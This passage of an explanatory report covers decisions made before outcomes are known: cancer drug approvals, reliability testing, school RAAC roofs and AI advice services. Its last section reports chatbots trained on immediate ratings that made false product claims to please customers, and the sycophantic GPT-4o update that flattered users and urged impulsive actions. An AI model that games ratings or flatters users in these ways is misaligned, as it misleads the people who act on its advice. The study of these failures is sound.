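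The confirmatory trial may also test the drug for a different use. In over 60% of conversions, the regular approval was for a different indication from the original, often an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes Cliff's concern that this leaves important questions open, especially when the confirmatory trial fails. A drug that does not help newly diagnosed patients might still help those who have run out of other treatments, but the trial would not have tested it on them.

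### What a late confirmation suggests

Tibau and colleagues found that the median wait for regular approval was 2.78 years for indications whose confirmatory trial had begun before the accelerated approval, and 5.59 years for the rest.

Part of this difference arises because the wait is measured from approval. If a trial takes five years and begins two years before approval, the wait after approval is three years, although the trial is no faster. An early start is still valuable because fewer patients take the drug before anyone knows whether it works. Recruiting may also be harder for a trial that starts after approval, since patients can get the drug without risking assignment to the comparison group. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval.

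Drugs that extended survival also received regular approval sooner, after a median of 2.15 years compared with 3.70 for the others. The longer a drug goes without confirmation, the more reason a patient or doctor has to doubt it. A third of the 102 indications had a survival benefit, and three quarters of those received regular approval within 3.4 years. More than half of the others were still waiting at that point, so by this estimate, at most a fifth of the indications still waiting had a survival benefit.

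These associations don't show that starting a trial sooner makes a drug better, or even that it causes the whole reduction in the wait. Companies may start trials early for the drugs they have most confidence in. A trial of a very effective drug can also end early, because a large difference in deaths crosses the interim boundary sooner. Tibau and colleagues probably underestimated the waits, because they left out 34 indications whose cases were still open.

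### Early access for Medicare patients

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what American patients gained and what taxpayers spent because the FDA did not wait. They studied 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, among patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They used insurance claims to estimate how many people took each drug before the indication was converted to regular approval or withdrawn. They used trial results to estimate how much longer these people lived than they would have on the standard treatment.

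| Outcome of early access | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Patients who received a drug early | 178,708 |
| Share taking drugs that extended survival | 45.3% |
| Share taking drugs for indications later withdrawn | 17% |
| Life years gained by the end of 2022 | 76,164 |
| Extra Medicare spending | $20.1 billion |
| Extra spending per life year gained | $263,371 |

The case for early access is that these patients could not have waited, since someone with a year to live cannot benefit from a drug that arrives in three years. The gain averages about five months per patient. Melanoma drugs alone added nearly 35,000 life years, at about $26,000 per life year. Some patients with advanced cancer also prefer an uncertain treatment now to a proven one later, although others want to be sure that a drug works.

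The case against early approval is that most of the patients and most of the money went to drugs that did not extend survival or had not been shown to. Breast cancer drugs cost an extra $4.5 million for each life year gained, and patients given the lymphoma drugs may have lost life years on balance. Naci and colleagues compare the average cost per life year with a common American threshold of $100,000 to $150,000. At $150,000 per life year, the total gain is worth $11.4 billion, well below the $20.1 billion spent. At $300,000 it is worth $22.8 billion, so whether the spending was worthwhile depends on how much society will pay for a year of life. It also depends on the drugs' prices, and Naci and colleagues suggest that Medicare could pay less until a company proves a benefit.

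Three approvals supplied 68.4% of the life years: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed in combination with other drugs for lung cancer. The other 87 indications together added about 24,000 life years. Waiting on every drug would have given up the three large successes, and regulators could not have approved only those three without knowing in advance which they were. First trials provide some information at the time of approval. In the data of Tibau and colleagues, drugs whose first trials suggested little benefit took longer to confirm, but this is a weak basis for picking three of the 90 indications.

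Slow confirmation also increases the share of patients who take ineffective drugs. In breast cancer, the average time to conversion or withdrawal was 16.3 months for indications with a survival benefit and 36.4 months for those without. Suppose one drug of each kind attracts 100 new patients a month. By the time the FDA decides, 1,630 people will have taken the effective drug and 3,640 the ineffective one, so 69% of the patients will have taken an ineffective drug even though half the drugs worked. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the estimated cost per life year fell to $178,728.

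The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out side effects and the cost of hospital care, which makes early access look better than it was. But it covers survival only through 2022, when some patients were still alive, and assumes no gain where survival data were missing. An industry-sponsored study estimated 263,000 life years for the United States. Naci and colleagues object that the study excluded 47% of the eligible indications and relied partly on trials without random assignment.

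### Using the first deaths along with the indicator

Some patients will usually have died by the time an early indicator is available, so the FDA can consider those deaths alongside the indicator without waiting for a complete record of survival. In *Dual‐Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval*, Ratta, Saint‐Hilary and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that would let a company request accelerated approval only if the drug improved the indicator and the deaths so far made it likely enough that the trial would eventually show a survival benefit.

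Suppose two drugs delay tumour growth equally well, and each is in a trial that will end after 300 deaths. After 100 deaths in each trial, the first has had 42 in the drug group and 58 in the comparison group, while the second has had 50 in each. With no prior assumptions about the drugs, the chance that the final result will be statistically significant is about 72% for the first and 8% for the second. A rule that required a chance of at least 50% would allow early approval of only the first drug, although neither trial has had enough deaths to establish whether the drug improves survival.

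The method suits the FDA's option of using a single randomized trial for both accelerated and regular approval. It does not work when the first trial has no comparison group, which was the case for most first trials in the sample of Tibau and colleagues. It also works poorly when very few patients have died, so Ratta and colleagues suggest adding data from earlier trials. Doing this again assumes that the earlier patients resemble the new ones.

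### AI-designed drugs

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports on two large trials in which 61.3% and 51.9% of patients taking the drug improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo. In another trial, described in pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, compared with 14% on a rival pill. The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027.

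Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Rentosertib is a clearer case, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the molecule and its target, a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the drug was well tolerated in a trial of 71 patients.

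The next trial will be much slower, with a conventional design of 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said AI had helped the company get from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

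| Stage | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 9 to 18 months in Insilico's fastest projects | Computation and laboratory work, which AI has shortened |
| Phase 1: safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | Watching how people react to the drug |
| Phase 2: first evidence that it works, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Recruitment and the course of the disease |
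| Phase 3: comparison with an alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Recruitment and the course of the disease |
| FDA review | Six months with priority, otherwise ten | Reading the evidence and deciding |

Insilico announced its phase 3 trial in July 2026 and expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and have results in December 2029. Recruitment takes up about 28 of the 41 months, and adding hospitals could shorten it, but the last patient must still take the drug for a year. The psoriasis trials could produce results after 16 weeks because skin clears quickly and clear skin is the outcome patients want, so researchers did not need an early indicator. This difference in delay comes from the diseases and would be the same if chemists had designed both drugs by hand.

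Work just before the first human trial may also be getting faster. Nexithon Technologies' *The CEO Swallowed His Own AI-Designed Painkiller* (2026) reports that another Insilico drug was first given to a human four months after it was selected as a candidate. Zhavoronkov was the only volunteer, so the trial gave some information on safety in one person but could not establish that the drug relieves pain.

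Most AI-designed drugs are still at an early stage. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. Many of the others are still in trials, so these figures are not success rates. Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, grew out of Google DeepMind's work on protein structures. It was still preparing its first trials in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

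AI could save patients more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. AIAIAI.FYI quotes FDA figures that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, so only about 6% pass all three. If better design doubled that share, the same number of trials would yield twice as many useful drugs, but each would take as long to test. It would also take years to find out whether the design had improved. Insilico identified rentosertib's target at the end of 2019 and expects the first phase 3 evidence on that choice ten years later.

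## Testing structures and equipment that take decades to fail

Engineers may have to wait decades to learn whether an aircraft's control system or a school roof is safe, while a phase 3 drug trial may last four years. Running many units at once shortens the wait for rare failures but not for failures that come with age, because after 10,000 new units have run for a year, each is only one year old.

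Treating failures caused by ageing as if they were rare random events is dangerous. Suppose a part never fails in its first 19 years and always fails in its twentieth. A manufacturer that runs 10,000 new parts for a year collects 10,000 years of operation without a failure. If the parts failed at a constant rate, this would be good evidence that they last more than 3,000 years on average, but all of them will fail within 20.

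### The rule of three

The figure of 3,000 years comes from a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If a unit fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

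p ≤ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of this length would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

A common requirement for a civil aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems. Demonstrating the rate by the rule of three takes 3 billion hours without a failure.

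| Units running continuously | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4 months |

One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the system. If engineers fix a bug halfway through, they can count the earlier hours only if they have reason to believe that the fix introduced no new fault.

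### Why testing software is not enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined several ways to avoid such long tests. They set a target ten times as strict, under which 10,000 copies of a system would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

One idea is to extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures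 less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. Testing may not reveal this problem, because if joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none.

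Engineers can also test some systems faster than they run in use. If a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time is 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. For a flight control system that receives ten inputs a second, it is 1.14 million years, because the tests run no faster than the flight itself. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulated inputs are realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

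The alternative is to start with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows that someone with no prior opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To expect a billion hours after so short a test, they would need to have been almost convinced beforehand. A developer's past success provides only modest support. If a method has produced ten systems that all met the requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting it.

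A mathematical proof can cover every possible input without anyone having to wait for those inputs to occur. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. Even then, the proof applies to a written description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested using such evidence to support a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults at all. This is useful for systems with long lives, because a program without faults will not fail however long it runs. If the probability of perfection is 99%, the chance that a software fault ever causes a failure is at most 1%.

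### Driverless cars

The rule of three also sets a demanding target for driverless cars. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In a widely cited study, the research organisation RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how earlier evidence can change this number. Suppose simulations and checks of the backup safety systems make engineers 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10%, which is that the car is just barely worse than a human. The calculation then has three steps:

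1. Before the road test, the odds in favour of the safe car are 9 to 1.
2. The safe car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the worse car has a 47% chance.
3. After such a record, the odds are 9 × 99/47, or about 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

The road test is therefore only a quarter as long as RAND's. But a car slightly worse than a human driver would pass it almost half the time, so most of the final confidence comes from the 90% confidence the engineers started with. If they start with only 10%, they need a test of 476 million miles.

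Software updates add to the miles required. After 69 million miles with one version, engineers who are 99% sure that the next version is no worse need another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, more than the first version needed.

Large fleets can accumulate these distances fairly quickly. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. Even if there had been no crash deaths over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. More common accidents provide evidence sooner. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. In a separate comparison covering about 50 million miles, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found 81% fewer injury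 crashes per mile. These results make it likely that deaths are rarer too, but they are only an early indicator of the death rate.

The records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. If the log records only that the monitor made an error, nobody can tell whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard. They find that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can be dangerously optimistic. When the monitor does brake, someone must also simulate what would have happened otherwise.

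### Accelerated ageing

Waiting is harder to avoid when equipment fails through age, but engineers can sometimes make it age faster. Heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that damage electronic parts. In an accelerated life test, engineers run batches of parts at several high temperatures, measure how quickly each batch fails, and use the pattern to predict the lifetime at normal temperature. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor:

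AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction rate depends on temperature. The constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvins. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a part that normally runs at 55°C (328 K) ages about 78 times as fast when tested at 125°C (398 K). A 1,000-hour test, which takes about six weeks, therefore simulates about nine years of use.

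The result depends heavily on the activation energy. With 0.6 eV, the same six weeks of testing correspond to less than five years, and with 0.8 eV, to more than 16. Engineers can estimate the activation energy by comparing lifetimes at different test temperatures, but they still have to assume that the reaction that causes failures in the tests also causes them at 55°C.

Suppose a part can fail in two ways, and heat affects one much more than the other.

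| Cause of failure | Activation energy | Life at 55°C | Life at 125°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation breaks down | 0.7 eV | 50 years | 5,600 hours |
| Seal leaks | 0.3 eV | 10 years | 13,600 hours |

In the oven at 125°C, the insulation fails first, after about eight months, so the engineers predict that the part will last 50 years. In use, the seal leaks after ten years. Testing more parts at 125°C would make the engineers more confident in the 50-year prediction without correcting it.

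Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in use. If a plastic case softens at 110°C, a part that would have lasted decades at 55°C may fail a test at 125°C. A hot, dry oven may also drive off the moisture that would have corroded the part, and steady heat does not reproduce the strain of daily warming and cooling. Engineers can reduce these risks by testing some parts at lower temperatures and checking that failed parts from the oven show the same damage as failed parts from the field. But a new product has no old parts from the field to compare.

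Accelerated stress testing does not work for software, which does not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails because of unexpected combinations of events, so there is usually no single stress to increase. Buildings wear out, but their decay often depends on leaks, alterations and neglect that a laboratory test may not include.

### Aerated concrete in British schools

Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) is a light, porous material that builders used mostly as planks for flat roofs. CROSS-UK's *Report 1224* says that aerated concrete typically weighs 20% to 30% as much as ordinary structural concrete, may have only 10% to 20% of the compressive strength, and bonds poorly with the steel bars inside it. RAAC reached Britain in the late 1950s, and builders used it until the 1990s. According to the surveyor Trevor Rushton, suppliers probably sold most of the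 panels between 1963 and 1968.

Some roof planks made of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) in the mid-1960s failed in the 1990s, after about 30 years. The Building Research Establishment reported cracks, excessive sagging and the beginnings of corrosion in *Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete planks designed before 1980* (1996), and advised owners to inspect older roofs. But it had not yet found evidence that the planks were a hazard to people in the buildings. Tes' *RAAC timeline* (2023) quotes similar advice from 1999, when the Standing Committee on Structural Safety urged schools to inspect older roofs but added that the deterioration did not generally threaten structural safety. Some owners replaced the planks or added supports, but many planks stayed in service.

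The roof of Singlewell Primary School in Kent collapsed on a weekend in July 2018, when nobody was inside. SCOSS reported that there had been little warning. The government and the Local Government Association alerted building owners that year. In May 2019 SCOSS warned that planks from before 1980 were past their expected service life and advised owners to consider replacing them.

The House of Commons Education Committee's *Foundations of Learning* (2026) reports that the Department for Education added RAAC to its survey of school buildings in February 2021 and sent a questionnaire to those responsible for schools in March 2022. The department's policy was to empty rooms only if surveyors rated the RAAC critical. In the summer of 2023, panels failed in two schools and a commercial building, although surveyors would have rated them non-critical on a visual inspection. One plank, in a school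 outside England, stayed wedged in place instead of falling, so experts could examine it for two days. They concluded that they would not have rated it critical before it failed.

On 31 August, days before the start of term, the department told schools to vacate every space with RAAC unless they had made it safe. Tes reports that 104 schools had to close buildings, 19 delayed the start of term, and four taught entirely online for a time. The final count was 234 schools and colleges with RAAC, about 1% of the total. Of these, 119 needed rebuilding or extensive refurbishment and 110 needed smaller repairs. By October 2025 the department had spent £211 million, and 62 of the 234 were free of RAAC.

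### What inspectors could have found earlier

For the oldest planks, serious damage took about 30 years to appear, and the government took almost another 30 to close the rooms. Much of the second delay was avoidable. Locating the RAAC did not require waiting for it to deteriorate, so a national survey could have recorded where it was as easily in 1996 as in 2021. Chris Goodier, an engineering professor at Loughborough University, told the Education Committee that very little was known about RAAC as a structural material even in 2023. Engineers could have learned more by loading planks from the oldest roofs until they broke. Those planks had already aged for decades, so engineers could have used the results to anticipate problems in newer roofs.

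Ordinary inspections could have prevented some failures. LABC's *SCOSS* describes an engineer's 2017 investigation of a school roof that fell into an empty classroom. Building work had left the planks with too little support at their ends, and blocked gutters then let water collect on the roof. A surveyor could have found both problems. Some planks had also been made with too few of the crossbars that hold the main steel bars in place, but finding this defect would have meant opening up the concrete or scanning it.

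Visual inspection was less useful for predicting which planks would fall. Surveyors had relied on sagging and cracks across the plank, but *Identifying problematic RAAC planks* (Rushton, 2019) reported that recent investigation had shown a much more serious risk of sudden failure. The reassurance of the 1990s was also weak evidence about the future, because thousands of roofs that have stood for 30 years show only that collapse is rare in that period. A roof may be much more dangerous in its fiftieth year. HSE's *Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) in England* has since estimated the probability of collapse, but its ranges are wide because there is little data.

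The Education Committee recommends surveying higher-risk types of school building at least every three to five years. How much this helps depends on how long the warning signs last. If cracks appear six months before a collapse and surveyors visit every four years, the chance that a visit will fall within those six months is one in eight.

### Monitoring with AI

AI could make more frequent inspections affordable. The engineering consultancy Thornton Tomasetti reports that a tool from Loughborough University detects RAAC defects such as hairline cracks with 95% accuracy. The usefulness of this figure depends on how many panels have defects. Suppose 50 panels in 1,000 are cracked. A tool that correctly classifies 95% of the cracked panels and 95% of the sound ones would find about 48 of the 50 and raise about 48 false alarms. A tool that labelled every panel sound would also be 95% accurate,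 but it would find no cracks. Owners therefore need to know what share of defects the tool misses and what share of sound panels it flags, preferably in buildings that its developers did not use for training.

Developers can validate a crack detector within days by asking engineers to examine the same panels. Validating a prediction of collapse is much harder. The panels that failed in 2023 would have passed a visual inspection, so a tool that matched expert inspectors perfectly would have passed them too. A camera may also miss defects that an inspector could uncover by hand. Thornton Tomasetti describes a public library where layers of paint hid widespread damage to the RAAC ceiling. A crack detector lowers the cost of checking a roof for visible damage, but it does not by itself show how long the roof will stand.

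Engineers could use the removal programme to test such predictions without waiting for roofs to fall. Before contractors take down a roof, engineers could use the tool to rate each panel. They could then load the removed panels in a laboratory until they broke. If the panels with the worst ratings broke under the lightest loads, owners would have more reason to trust the tool in the buildings where RAAC remains.

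## Correcting AI advice before its consequences arrive

The owner of a doubtful roof can close the room below it while engineers test the panels. A company whose AI system gives advice usually keeps the system running before anyone knows how the earlier advice turned out. The number of outstanding cases then builds up to

outstanding cases = recommendations per day × feedback delay in days

Suppose a service makes 5,000 recommendations a day, 2% of them are harmful, and each outcome takes 180 days to appear. By the time the first outcomes appear, the service has made 900,000 recommendations, of which 18,000 are harmful. It makes another 100 harmful recommendations each day while the company decides what to do.

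The company learns very little from most of this exposure. If it can recognise the harmful cases when they appear, the 5,000 recommendations from the first day are enough to estimate the 2% rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The other 179 days of advice make the estimate somewhat more precise, but they put 895,000 more people at risk.

Growth makes a service's record less informative. If the number of recommendations doubles every 90 days, three quarters of all the service's advice is less than 180 days old, however long it has been running. If results take 180 days to arrive, the service can have years of good results that cover only a quarter of its advice.

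Advice does harm only if people act on it, and many do. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers and relationships, and later reported following its advice. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. People may therefore reject some bad advice, but this does little to protect them from a mistake that comes with a convincing explanation.

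### One model, one mistake

If 1,000 people working separately made the 5,000 daily recommendations, their mistakes would mostly differ, and the number of harmful recommendations would stay close to 18,000 in each 180-day period. A single model can give everyone the same bad advice. If its advice on a subject has a 98% chance of being sound and a 2% chance of harming everyone who receives it, the expected number of harmful recommendations is still 18,000, but the actual number is either zero or 900,000.

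A shared mistake is easier to correct once someone finds it, because one change to the model stops it everywhere. Until then, it can reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, all with the same default personality.

### Why immediate approval is a poor training signal

Developers often train AI advisers on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater who has just read some advice does not know how it will turn out, so the rating depends partly on a prediction, which the advice can influence. For example, a chatbot that exaggerates a product's good points makes the customer expect a better result and rate the chatbot higher. Ratings are therefore an early indicator that the model can raise without improving the outcome.

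Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated consequence before judging the advice. They used three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In the shopping task, training worked as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, which the customer cannot see.
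2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A world model, which here is a language model that predicts what happens next, supplies the consequence, such as the discovery that the television lacks 8K resolution.
4. A judge compares two such interactions and chooses the better one.
5. An update to the chatbot makes replies like the preferred ones more likely.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots with a judge that did not see the consequence. The same large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the judge and the world model. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

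They measured the customer's true utility separately. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and utility rose.

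Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained shopping chatbots in 10 scenarios, randomly assigning half of the people to each version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
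| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference and might have kept the worse one.

The benefit also extended slightly beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.50.

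### What if the simulation is wrong?

A simulated consequence may be false, but Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the model is not given the conversation. The chatbot therefore cannot get a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. Their mathematical argument for this holds even when the chatbot's own model of the world supplies the consequences.

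This addresses the concern about deception but not the one about mistakes. If the world model wrongly treats a risky diet as harmless, the judge will approve advice to try it, and training will make the chatbot recommend it more often.

The shopping task hardly tested this problem, because the answer was already in the table. Nobody has such a table for how a career change will turn out in ten years, so a simulator would have to predict it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations. For advice with late effects, hindsight simulation is therefore most useful for discouraging false promises about facts that someone can already check. Developers still need real outcomes to find the simulator's errors.

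### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please users. The model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

One change in the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Simon Willison quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

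Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
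| Thursday 24 | Began the release |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI could act within days because it could see the fault in the replies themselves, without finding out what had happened to anyone who followed them. A model that gave calm, well-argued but mistaken advice about pensions would probably have passed the same checks and stayed in service.

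Restoring the old version also changed only future replies. If one in 10,000 of the 500 million weekly users had made a decision they would later regret, the rollback would not have undone any of those 50,000 decisions.

Waiting for real outcomes would have been hard to fit into OpenAI's release schedule. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. With a delay of 180 days, OpenAI would have replaced a version at least twice before its outcomes were known. OpenAI instead promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good, and to let volunteers try some updates first. Both measures rely on people judging the advice before its consequences are known, so they work best for faults that a careful reader can see.

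Sycophancy was not limited to this update. According to *Tailored to you*, Cheng and colleagues found that advice from several language models was more sycophantic than advice from people, and that exposure over time can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives. A thumbs-up at the end of one conversation cannot measure this long-term effect.

### A procedure for acting under delay

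A company that has to give advice before the outcomes arrive can limit the damage in five steps:

1. Sort the decisions by whether people can still reverse them when the result becomes known.
2. Release the advice in stages, no faster than outcomes return.
3. Log who received which advice, from which version of the model, and whether they followed it.
4. Choose early warnings in advance, and the level at which the service will stop.
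5. Keep a way to contact people and replace the advice.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends on timing. A shop may accept returns for 30 days, but that doesn't help if a fault takes 60 days to appear. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Advice | How long the person can reverse it | When the result is known | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a particular laptop | 30 days | Within a week | Release quickly and make returns easy |
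| Put less money into a pension | Years, but the lost growth is hard to replace | After decades | Release slowly and review people's plans regularly |
| Resign from a job | A few days | After months | Have a person review the advice first |
| Have an operation | Not at all | After months or years | Require strong evidence from elsewhere |

Staging limits how many people one mistake can reach. If the service in the first example gave advice to 1,000 people and then waited 180 days, about 20 people would receive harmful advice instead of 18,000. With stages of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people, the service could open fully after three waits, or about 18 months.

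Each stage must also be large enough to reveal the harm. Suppose 5% of people would have a bad outcome without the advice, and the advice raises this to 7%. With 1,000 people in the advised group and 1,000 in a comparison group, the expected counts are 70 and 50, a difference of only about 1.9 standard errors. With 5,000 in each group, the difference is about 4.2 standard errors. Without a comparison group, the company might not notice the extra cases.

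A company should fix the stopping level before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. For example, it might expect 1% of users to report a serious problem within a week and decide to stop if six of the first 200 do. If the true rate is 1%, this rule stops the service by mistake about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, the rule stops the service about 94% of the time. Staff can check the count every day without adding false alarms, because the total can only rise. But the rule cannot detect harm that produces no complaints in the first week.

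A recall can help only people who still have time to change course. Suppose the harm becomes permanent after 90 days but is visible only after 180. When the company discovers the problem on day 180, half of the 18,000 harmful recommendations are less than 90 days old, so a recall could still protect about 9,000 people. If the company cannot tell which recommendations are harmful, it has to contact all 450,000 people who received advice in the last 90 days. A log of what each person was told, and why, could considerably reduce that number.

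### Comparing the cost of waiting with the value of learning

Waiting also delays the benefits of good advice. Suppose the company is 90% sure that a new kind of advice is good. If it is good, each person who receives it gains $20, and if it is bad, each loses $300. The company can advise 5,000 people a day from now on, or advise 5,000 people on one day and wait 180 days for their outcomes. Assume that those outcomes will show for certain whether the advice is good, and that the company will stop giving it if it is bad.

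| Choice | Expected value in the first 180 days | Expected value in the next 180 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | −$10.8 million | $16.2 million | $5.4 million |
| Trial of 5,000 people, then decide | −$0.06 million | $16.2 million | $16.1 million |
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first figure for the full release comes from 900,000 people, each with a 90% chance of gaining $20 and a 10% chance of losing $300. In the second period, the company gives the advice only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.9 × $20 × 900,000 = $16.2 million for both the full release and the trial. By waiting, the company therefore gives up about $16.1 million of expected benefit but avoids about $26.9 million of expected harm.

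The full release becomes the better choice if people can undo most of the damage. If a recall reduced the loss from $300 to $100 a person, a full release would be worth $7.2 million in the first period and $23.4 million in total, compared with about $16.2 million for the trial. The two choices are worth the same when the loss is $180 a person. A good log and a working recall system can therefore justify a faster release.

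A longer delay increases how much is at stake in this example but doesn't change which choice is better, because the lost benefit and the avoided harm grow by nearly the same proportion. The choice depends more on the 90%, which is the figure that a company eager to release its product is most likely to overestimate. At 95%, the full release is already slightly better than the trial.

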